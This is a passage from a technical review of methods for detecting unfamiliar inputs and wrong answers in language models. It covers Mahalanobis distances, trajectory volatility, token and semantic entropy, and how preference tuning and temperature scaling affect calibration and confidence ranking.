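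The mismatch in the news row is harder to justify, because the distance separated the 2014 news from the familiar sentences fairly well even though the model translated the news better. An operator who used the score to withhold bad translations would have withheld many good ones.

Each model had a single task. Ren and colleagues fitted the distances on data from the same collections used to train the models, and those collections contained the kind of text the models were meant to handle. An assistant's training data can differ from the requests its operator intends it to handle, but the two matched here, so the tests provide little evidence about the fourth premise. They do show that the distance still works when a model outputs free text instead of labels, provided the reference is clear.

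### When different questions have the same answer

The output distance relies on answers to unfamiliar questions looking unfamiliar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* that this is a poor assumption in mathematics. "1 + 3" and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 belong to very different parts of the subject, but the answer to both is 4.

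Even different mathematical answers use the same few tokens, mostly digits and symbols. Wang and colleagues counted only 16 distinct tokens in 5,663 tokens of answers to hard arithmetic problems and 107 in 5,234 tokens of algebra answers, compared with 1,832 in a 5,000-token sample of translations. Because the output vector is an average over the answer's tokens, answers from different fields end up close together, which Wang and colleagues call "pattern collapse".

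Similarity scores between questions can also be misleading. A separate sentence encoder rated "2+3+4=?" as more similar to a product of powers of $x$ and $y$ (cosine similarity 0.83) than to "8-0+9=?" (0.65), although a child who could solve the first sum could also solve the second.

Their remedy is to follow the vector through the network instead of looking only at where it ends up. At each layer $l$ they average the vectors of the answer's tokens into $y_l$, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance $f(y_l)$ from the familiar answers at that layer. The trajectory volatility score is the average change in this distance from one layer to the next:

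$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big| f(y_l) - f(y_{l-1}) \big|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. If the distances at four successive points are 10, 12, 13 and 13, the changes are 2, 1 and 0 and the score is 1. If they are 10, 25, 40 and 13, the changes are 15, 15 and 27 and the score is 19. The final distance is 13 in both cases, so the ordinary output distance could not distinguish the two answers.

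In a 32-layer Llama 2, the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar problems changed similarly up to about layer 20. After that, the familiar ones stabilized within a few layers, while the unfamiliar ones kept changing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has mostly solved the familiar problems by then. They also give a theorem to explain why overlapping answers should make trajectories differ more, but the proof assumes a uniform probability distribution over all of $d$-dimensional space, which does not exist, so the support for the method is empirical.

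They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the smaller GPT-2 XL on MultiArith, a set of easy word problems. They used five other sets of school word problems as near shifts, and much harder problems from algebra, geometry and other fields as far shifts.

| Score | Llama 2, near | Llama 2, far | GPT-2 XL, near | GPT-2 XL, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 59.4 | 85.6 | 73.7 | 80.8 |
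| Mahalanobis, input | 60.3 | 75.9 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 44.5 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Trajectory volatility | 92.6 | 98.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over five datasets in each column, from Wang and colleagues.*

The improvement on near shifts is very large for Llama 2, but the explanation for it is less convincing. GPT-2 XL was trained to write the same kind of answers from the same few tokens, and its output distance still reached 79.3%, so overlapping answers can't be the only reason the output distance failed on Llama 2. The input distance was also at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues took its vectors from the first layer, where the network has done hardly any processing, whereas Ren and colleagues had used the encoder's last layer.

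MultiArith has only 600 problems, 360 for training and 240 for testing. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on many random samples of the unfamiliar problems to reduce noise, but this cannot add variety to the 240 familiar ones. AddSub, one of the near-shift sets, also remained difficult to distinguish from the familiar problems. A threshold that flags 95% of its problems also flags 83% of the familiar ones.

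More importantly, these findings may not apply to current assistants. Wang and colleagues chose problems that the original models could not do, and Llama 2 solved none of the 1,318 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Current assistants solve such problems easily, and they write out their reasoning before the answer, which makes the output tokens more varied. To see whether longer outputs would help, Wang and colleagues replaced the bare answers with written solutions and measured ordinary Mahalanobis distances between fields of mathematics. The AUROC ranged from 40% to 92% depending on which field was the reference. But those vectors came from the separate sentence encoder, so it is still unclear how well the distance would work on an assistant's own vectors when it writes out its reasoning.

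### A general model without fine-tuning

All the distances so far came from models that researchers had trained for the task. An operator deploying a general assistant would prefer to leave the model unchanged, collect some in-scope requests, and fit a Gaussian to the vectors the model already computes for them.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this with three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family. They averaged each input's token vectors and fitted a single Gaussian without labels or a background set. One test used the CLINC150 requests, with out-of-scope requests as the unfamiliar inputs. The other used film-review sentences as the reference and text from several other collections as the unfamiliar inputs.

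They compared this Gaussian with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate detector. ReSCOPED trains a small extra network to remove noise from the reference vectors, then checks whether the slope and curvature of the density around a new vector are typical. The Gaussian describes the overall shape of the reference set, while ReSCOPED can pick up local detail, such as a gap between two clusters.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | Film reviews, Mahalanobis | Film reviews, ReSCOPED |
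|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

*AUROC in percent, from Barkley and colleagues. BERT is an older encoder similar to RoBERTa.*

The plain distance improved with each increase in model size on CLINC150, a near shift, but not on film reviews, where the old BERT model still had the best result. The difference between the two detectors almost disappeared in the largest model, as it did in the image models that Barkley and colleagues also tested. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. For text, this conclusion rests on two benchmarks and three models from one family, the largest of which is small by current standards.

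The distance score's 90.3% is attractive to an operator because it requires no labels and no training, but trained methods scored higher. The RoBERTa classifier of Podolskiy and colleagues, tuned on all 150 intents, reached 98.4% on the same kind of out-of-scope requests, and the ratio between a fine-tuned and a base model reached 91.7%. On half of Banking77's intents, a harder scope, the distance score reached only 70%.

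Barkley and colleagues list their checkpoint as the plain Qwen3-4B, which went through both pretraining and post-training according to Qwen, the team that makes the models. The phrase "pretrained representations" in the paper's title suggests a base model, but Qwen publishes the version with only pretraining separately, under a name ending in "Base". The 90.3% therefore shows that distance scores can work on an assistant. Finding out whether post-training helped or harmed the signal would require the same test on the base version.

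The detector can also stop a request before the assistant answers, because it needs only the vectors that the model computes while processing the prompt. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and the Gaussian adds less. The detector could also update the score after every word of a long prompt, although Barkley and colleagues found the score unstable over the first few words.

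### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

The tests so far measured how well the distances detect novelty, but the legal and news sentences suggested that novelty is a poor guide to quality. Ren and colleagues measured the connection directly. They had people rate 100 of the PEGASUS summaries from each of four datasets, then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking by rating with the ranking by each score. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

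Among the BBC articles, perplexity had a tau of 0.26 and the relative distance of the summary only 0.05. Across all four datasets pooled, the distance did better, with 0.39 against 0.30 for perplexity. This is probably mainly because quality differed so much between datasets, from an average rating of 0.70 on the BBC articles down to 0.38 on chat dialogues. A score that separates the datasets will then predict quality fairly well, even if it contains no information about the individual summary.

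But the distance also had a tau of 0.31 within the chat dialogues, where perplexity's tau fell to 0.07. On very unfamiliar inputs, the summaries that look least like human ones may be the worst. The two scores complement each other, and adding their percentile ranks raised the pooled tau to 0.42.

An assistant's errors are often mistakes on ordinary questions, where the pooled result offers little help. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the distances on such errors, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. They judged each score by the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is again no better than chance. With one average vector per answer, the plain and relative distances mostly had ratios close to or below zero. They gave a useful signal only on school arithmetic, and sequence probability was better even there.

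One likely cause is the averaging. Suppose the two tokens of an answer sit at +3 and −3 along a dimension with mean 0 and variance 1. Both are three standard deviations from normal, but their average is 0, and so is its distance. If one computes the distances first and averages them afterwards, the answer gets (9 + 9)/2 = 9. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore measure every token separately, at every layer:

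$$U_l(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_l(y_t)-\mu_l)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1} (h_l(y_t)-\mu_l)$$

They also changed the reference set. The full method has four steps:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions and mark the answers, either by exact match or with an automatic score of factual consistency.
2. At each layer, fit the mean and covariance to the tokens of the *good* answers only.
3. For a new answer, compute $U_l$ at every layer. The relative version also subtracts the distance to tokens that the model wrote in response to background prompts.
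4. Compress these numbers into ten with principal component analysis, because neighbouring layers give nearly the same value, and feed them to a linear regression that predicts the quality of the answer.

Compared with fitting on all answers, the selection in step 2 raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Middle layers usually worked better than the last layer. With good answers as the reference, the score measures how far an answer is from what the model writes when it is right. This is sensible for catching errors, but it no longer measures novelty, and the operator needs marked answers to compute it.

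| Score | Medical questions | TruthfulQA | Science questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Distance regression | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Distance regression with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The same, task left out of training | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hybrid, task left out of training | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

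*Prediction-rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 with the relative version of the token-level distance, from Vazhentsev and colleagues. The hybrid relies on sequence probability alone when the distance score is low, and otherwise mixes the rankings of the two.*

By itself, the distance regression beat sequence probability in 10 of 16 comparisons on Llama 3.1 (some datasets had two measures of quality). It did clearly better on medical and exam questions but clearly worse on trivia (0.39 against 0.69), where the answers are short. The combination scored best on many tasks, including arithmetic, where it scored 0.64 against 0.38 for sequence probability. It added 8% to the running time, while the methods that sample several answers added more than 300%. A few hundred marked answers usually gave most of the benefit.

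The Llama and Gemma models were probably base models, since the paper labels only Mistral 7B as "Instruct". Its prompts for five of the eleven datasets also began with five worked examples, which suits a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. Only the Mistral test used a model that is certainly instruction-tuned. It measured how well each method separated true from false claims in long answers. The distance regression had an AUROC of 64.7%, slightly above the 62.0% of plain token probability and below the 71.6% of claim-conditioned probability. The hybrid, which combines the distance with claim-conditioned probability, reached 75.0%. SAPLMA, another detector that learns from internal vectors, scored 48.9% on the same claims, so learning from the distances seems more robust than learning from the vectors directly.

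The results are less encouraging when a task is left out of training. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on 400 examples from each of the other datasets and tested it on the missing one. On medical questions and TruthfulQA, the regression with sequence probability did worse than sequence probability alone. The hybrid held up better, but mostly it only matched sequence probability, which needs no training. Its one large gain was on exam questions, where it did better without training on the task than with it. This is hard to explain and suggests that individual results in the table are not very stable.

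An assistant constantly receives new kinds of requests, and nobody grades most of its answers. Results on held-out tasks are therefore a better guide to the performance an operator would get than results on familiar tasks.

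## Token entropy and semantic entropy as substitutes

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the things it could write. Researchers have computed it for assistants over both the next token and the meaning of the whole answer. Distance scores require a reference set, and the versions that detect errors also require answers graded for correctness, whereas entropy requires only some examples to set the threshold.

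### Entropy at each token

If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, the token entropy at that step is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Token entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 if 100,000 tokens are equally likely.

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas entropy also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats if a single other token has the remaining 0.5, and 3.80 nats if 500 other tokens have 0.001 each, but the perplexity is the same in both cases.

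Customers of closed assistants can compute entropy only from the tokens that the interface lists. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek list the 20 most likely tokens, and says that entropy computed from these should be slightly too low. That is reasonable when the 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability, but in the example with 500 alternatives, the entropy terms for the top 20 tokens add up to only 0.48 nats.

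An answer's entropy score is usually the mean of its token entropies. Like perplexity, the mean can stay low even when the model is uncertain about one token, such as the year of birth in a long biography. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in long written reasoning, where the few high-entropy tokens often mark the choices that determine how the rest of the reasoning goes.

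The maximum token entropy preserves the high value at the year but ignores every other token, so an answer with one doubtful token can score as high as an answer with ten. It also tends to rise with length, since each extra token is another chance of a high value. The highest value may come from the start of a sentence, where many words would fit.

A third option is to pool scores from only the tokens that matter. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) takes the maximum over a chosen span. TokenSAR, which *CoT-UQ* (2025) uses as a baseline, weights each token's negative log-probability by its relevance to the sentence. This approach needs a separate method to pick the tokens, and it misses any error in a token with little weight.

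Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean $\bar h$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h) \cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers with an entropy of at most $z$. If 60% of those tokens have an entropy no higher than an answer's mean and 98% have one no higher than its maximum, the score is √(0.60 × 0.98) = 0.77. Of 44 ways of pooling token entropies, this one ranked best across ten instruction-tuned models and eight question-answering datasets. Its advantage over the mean alone was only 0.7 points of AUROC, but the answers typically had 4 to 15 tokens, so averaging could obscure little of the variation among them.

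Wrong answers in the reference set, which is meant to contain correct ones, hardly affect performance. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of the reference tokens with tokens from wrong answers, the median AUROC stayed at 65.3%. Because $\hat F_0$ never decreases, it preserves the order of the means and the order of the maxima, and affects only how the two trade off. It just puts them on a common scale, so the reference set matters much less here than it does for a Mahalanobis distance.

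### Entropy over meanings

Adding up the token entropies along an answer, and averaging over all the answers the model might write, gives exactly the entropy over complete wordings. Token entropy is therefore high whenever there are many ways to phrase an answer, even if they all say the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to remove this effect. It takes three steps:

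1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. A smaller model trained to judge entailment reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, and compute the entropy over groups.

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

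A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as $p(c \mid x)$, so it needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose someone asks a bank's assistant when a branch opens, and the assistant answers "At 9" with probability 0.40, "It opens at 9" with 0.35 and "9 a.m." with 0.25. All three answers are correct and mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0, while the entropy over wordings is 1.08 nats. If the answers were "At 9", "At 10" and "At 8", with the same probabilities, both entropies would be 1.08 nats.

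Now suppose the branch has changed its hours and the assistant says "At 9" every time. Both entropies are 0, as they would be for a correct answer that never varied. Semantic Energy is an attempt to catch such cases.

Grouping answers by meaning can only merge outcomes, so the entropy over meanings is never higher than the entropy over wordings. Semantic entropy removes variation in phrasing, but it can't detect uncertainty that isn't reflected in the token probabilities.

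This makes an example in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) hard to accept as it stands. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then came out as D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper concludes that the model has high confidence in its tokens but low confidence in its answer. But if "D" had had all the probability, all five samples would have been "D". The two measurements presumably used different settings, such as different temperatures, so the gap between them is not evidence that semantic entropy detects uncertainty that is missing from the token probabilities.

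The score also depends on how accurately the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the entailment judgments right 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on questions about a passage. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case, a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. The model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The year does not entail the day, so the method formed two groups and raised a false alarm.

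Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that semantic entropy has become less effective as newer models write longer sentences, because it ignores how far apart the groups of answers are. Longer answers contain more details that can differ, and semantic entropy treats two answers that differ in one detail the same as two that have nothing in common. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, cluster the answers by their sentence vectors instead of by entailment, with only a limited loss of accuracy.

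### From early models to current assistants

Semantic entropy did well in its first tests, which Kuhn and colleagues ran on OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 83% on trivia questions and 77% on questions about a passage. When the model got a trivia question right, its ten samples had 1.9 distinct meanings on average, compared with 3.9 when it got the question wrong. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave AUROCs of 79% on trivia and 66% on passage questions.

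Farquhar and colleagues moved to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for an entropy that ignored meaning. (That baseline used length-normalised probabilities of whole answers, so it was not mean token entropy.)

Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors called confabulations, which are arbitrary and change with the random seed. It cannot detect consistent errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. Preference tuning may add to the problem by making samples more alike.

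On somewhat newer assistants, the advantage over token entropy disappears in the tests that Villani and colleagues ran.

| Model | Token entropy, mean and maximum combined | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5 | 56.3 |

*AUROC in percent for detecting wrong answers, averaged here over the eight datasets of Villani and colleagues. All three models are instruction-tuned.*

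The widest gap was on school arithmetic, where GPT-4.1 scored 76.9% with token entropy and 46.9% with semantic entropy. The counting version scored 47.9% there with an unusually small margin of error, as one would expect if the samples nearly always formed a single group. The score would then be zero for almost every question and could not rank them.

These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Farquhar and colleagues asked questions without supporting passages, while several of the newer datasets include them, which leaves less room for arbitrary guesses. GPT-4.1 also makes few mistakes on some of these datasets, so its individual figures are uncertain by about five points. Still, a method that requires ten samples should do better than one that requires a single answer, and here it did worse.

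Token entropy and semantic entropy each detect some errors that the other misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore pools token uncertainty over the samples already drawn for semantic entropy, which requires no extra generation. It reports that consistently confident errors remain hard to detect.

Token entropy and semantic entropy have more difficulty still with long, specialised documents. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) looked for unsupported statements in hospital discharge summaries, half written by doctors and half by a language model. With two medical language models, token entropy had an AUROC between 43% and 54%, and semantic entropy between 54% and 64%.

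Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy was working as intended, because the models were reading existing text instead of writing it. For semantic entropy, the experimenters had to ask the model to explain each sentence ten times and compare the explanations. Their own detector reached 88–94%. It compares the model's predictions with and without the patient's record and learns from statements that experts have marked.

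### Three reasons for high entropy

A single entropy value does not show why an assistant's answers vary. The assistant may lack the knowledge, in which case it should look the answer up or decline. It can also vary because the question has several valid answers, and then it can give one of them. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant should ask what the user means.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the three with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has a version with one correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a crucial detail removed. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two acceptable answers. A question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes ambiguous when "those tournaments" replaces their names. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked, edited or rejected every one.

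The study compared 16 methods on five instruction-tuned models. Five methods use token probabilities, five use agreement among samples, five, including semantic entropy, combine the two, and the last asks the model to state the probability that its answer is right. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
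|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 78.1 / 80.7 | 76.1 / 81.3 | 77.1 / 78.2 | 75.7 / 78.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 79.5 / 80.4 | 74.9 / 73.8 | 70.7 / 73.4 | 68.8 / 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78.9 / 76.7 | 77.3 / 76.1 | 73.1 / 71.5 | 71.7 / 70.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 79.5 / 84.7 | 60.5 / 64.8 | 73.7 / 74.5 | 68.5 / 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 / 73.1 | 59.6 / 62.0 | 72.3 / 71.5 | 67.1 / 69.9 |

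*AUROC in percent for telling correct responses from incorrect ones, mean token entropy first and semantic entropy second, from* Why Don't You Know?

Adding ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC of both entropies on every model, by 1 to 10 points. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They instead answered one interpretation, often with the same answer in every sample, so entropy was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong.

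Entropy was still higher on ambiguous questions than on questions the models answered correctly. GPT-4.1 answered only 28 of the clear single-answer questions incorrectly, so nearly all the responses counted as incorrect in its mixed test were answers to the 539 ambiguous questions. Its AUROC of about 72% therefore means that ambiguity raised its entropy, but not enough to detect ambiguity reliably.

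Questions with several valid answers cause the opposite error. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ valid answers, the entropy is $\log N$, however well it has learned them. For eight animals that live in the desert, that is 2.08 nats. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't lower the entropy, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things.

The two largest models lost the most, between 11 and 20 points. The paper suggests that smaller models may repeat the only valid answer they have learned, while larger ones alternate among several. If so, entropy will become a worse guide to errors on such questions as models improve.

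The same problem appears on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, two reasoning models that do not provide token probabilities. The study tested five methods that need only text and scored them by the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than chance. The method closest to semantic entropy counts the distinct meanings among the samples. For GPT-5.4, its ratio fell from 0.44 on single-answer questions to 0.18 on questions with several answers, and to 0.36 when ambiguous questions were added to the single-answer ones. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 0.34, −0.03 and 0.27. Asking GPT-5.4 for a probability produced smaller drops, with ratios of 0.63, 0.48 and 0.58.

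One can also compute semantic entropy itself on a reasoning model by grouping only the final answers, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does. But that paper uses agreement among those answers to choose examples for further training and does not test it as an alarm.

### Unfamiliar prompts

All of these experiments measure error detection. Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy generalises to new tasks, meaning that it still finds wrong answers on a dataset it was not tuned for. An operator can't tell from it that the dataset is new.

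No study seems to have directly tested either entropy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts to an assistant, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library that includes both entropies, recommends density scores such as the Mahalanobis distance for spotting unfamiliar inputs and information-based scores such as entropy for ambiguous ones. That recommendation comes from earlier work, as the paper's own experiments measure the quality of outputs. *AP-OOD* (2026) warns that a model trained to summarise news may be overconfident when given a cooking recipe. Its detector uses token vectors instead of output probabilities and was tested on summarisation and translation.

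One might compute entropy on the prompt itself, before the assistant answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) does this to predict whether the model can answer. The method is poorly suited to detecting novelty because the entropy at each position depends only on the text before it. If a customer writes "My bank card has been marinated", the model assigns most of the probability for the last word to words like "stolen" or "lost", so the entropy there is low whatever the customer wrote. The odd word can affect entropy only at later positions, but it raises perplexity immediately because perplexity uses the probability of the word itself.

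Entropy computed on the answer rises for an unfamiliar prompt only if the unfamiliarity makes the answers vary. A message in Swahili reporting a lost card may be unfamiliar but get the same good answer every time, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. A request to suggest a name for a savings account is ordinary, but the suggestions will differ and the entropy will be high. Measuring how much entropy depends on familiarity itself would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar prompts that are equally clear and have the same number of valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* uses matched questions that vary clarity and the number of valid answers, but not familiarity.

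## Calibration after instruction tuning and preference tuning

Softmax confidence, perplexity and token entropy all depend on a model's token probabilities, which post-training changes. Many papers report that post-training makes assistants overconfident. The fifth premise, however, is about discrimination, which depends on a score's ranking, and overconfidence can leave that ranking intact or ruin it. The mathematics of preference tuning shows how either can happen.

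### Why preference tuning sharpens probabilities

RLHF pushes a model towards answers that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before tuning, and $R(x, y)$ the reward. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

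The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(p/p_0)$ over the tuned model's answers, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the optimum:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by solving the formula for $R$ and substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $p = p^*$.

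For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} \cdot e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant whether a transfer is free, and the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, so the odds of "yes" are 1.5. If the reward for "yes" is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds by $e^4 = 54.6$. This raises the odds to 81.9 and the probability of "yes" to 0.988.

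This calculation doesn't depend on whether the transfer is free. If the extra reward was for a friendlier tone, the model has become almost certain without learning anything about transfers. If the "no" answer had been the friendlier one, the same reward gap would have raised the probability of "no" from 0.40 to 0.973.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. This is consistent with the formula, in which an answer that starts with zero probability still has zero probability at the optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the example shows which way the objective shifts probabilities but not how far they have shifted in a given assistant.

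Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the result of preference tuning as "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched human preferences would choose it 70% of the time, but a tuned model chooses it more often. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

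### What a temperature can undo

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant $T$, which also divides the log-odds by $T$. After tuning, the log-odds of "yes" are 4.41, which is a probability of 0.988. Dividing by $T = 2.5$ gives log-odds of 1.76, or a probability of 0.85, which is less overconfident but still far from the original 0.60.

A temperature of about 10.9 would restore 0.60 here. In the case where "no" had the friendlier wording, the same temperature would give "no" a probability of 0.58, although the starting model gave it 0.40. No temperature can bring that probability below one half. Tuning added a number to the log-odds, and dividing by a temperature cannot remove that number unless it is proportional to the original log-odds.

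Temperature scaling can undo preference tuning exactly if the reward $R$ is proportional to the log-probability of the answer under the starting model, $R = c \log p_0$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimum is then proportional to $p_0^{\,1 + c/\beta}$, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ recovers $p_0$. How well temperature scaling works therefore roughly indicates what the reward reinforced.

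### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

If tuning added 4 to the log-odds of every top answer, a probability of 0.60 would become 0.988 and 0.90 would become 0.998. Calibration would be very poor, but the answers would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change.

Tuning can make the confidence ranking worse when it raises the log-odds of different answers by different amounts. If an answer at 0.60 gains 4 in log-odds and an answer at 0.90 gains 1, they end up at 0.988 and 0.961, so the answer that was less certain before tuning now ranks higher. A reward for style could easily cause this, because some questions leave more room for style than others.

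An OOD alarm depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that 95% of the reference examples pass. If tuning stretches the scores without changing their order, and the operator resets the threshold by the same rule, exactly the same inputs pass. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. They are right about a user who reads "80% sure" and has to decide what to do, but AUROC is more useful for an alarm whose threshold is set on examples.

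A model can also be well calibrated but useless. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on their calibration loss alone, it reached a calibration error near zero by guessing at random, with 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite case. The researchers gave a 52-billion-parameter base model an extra output and trained it on trivia to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. On arithmetic problems, which this training did not include, the output separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 92.8%, but its probabilities were much less reliable. Adding other tasks, including arithmetic, to the training data raised the AUROC to 98.7% and cut the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.194 to 0.042.

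Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first within a question, so it leaves accuracy alone. With two options it also preserves the order of the top probabilities across questions, because the top probability depends only on the gap between two logits. With three or more options it can change that order:

| Logits | Top probability at $T = 1$ | Top probability at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
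| 3, 0, −10 | 0.953 | 0.765 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.712 |

Temperature can raise or lower the AUROC of softmax confidence on multiple-choice questions because it can change how the questions rank by confidence. For example, if the top answer has one serious rival in the first question and two in the second, a higher temperature gives both rivals in the second question more probability, and its confidence can fall below that of the first. The same applies to sequence probability, where every token is a choice among the whole vocabulary.

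Ties are a harder problem, since no transformation of the scores can separate two equal numbers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Assigning all the tied questions their average accuracy calibrates them perfectly, but there is still no way to choose which of them to check based on the score. Using full-precision log-probabilities may avoid some ties, if the interface supplies them.

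### The first studies, 2022–2023

The early experiments used models that are now far out of date, but later papers still rely on their conclusions, which disagree.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. In what they call a quick experiment, they then tested versions tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but using a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. One would expect this if the reward had mostly amplified preferences the base models already had. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

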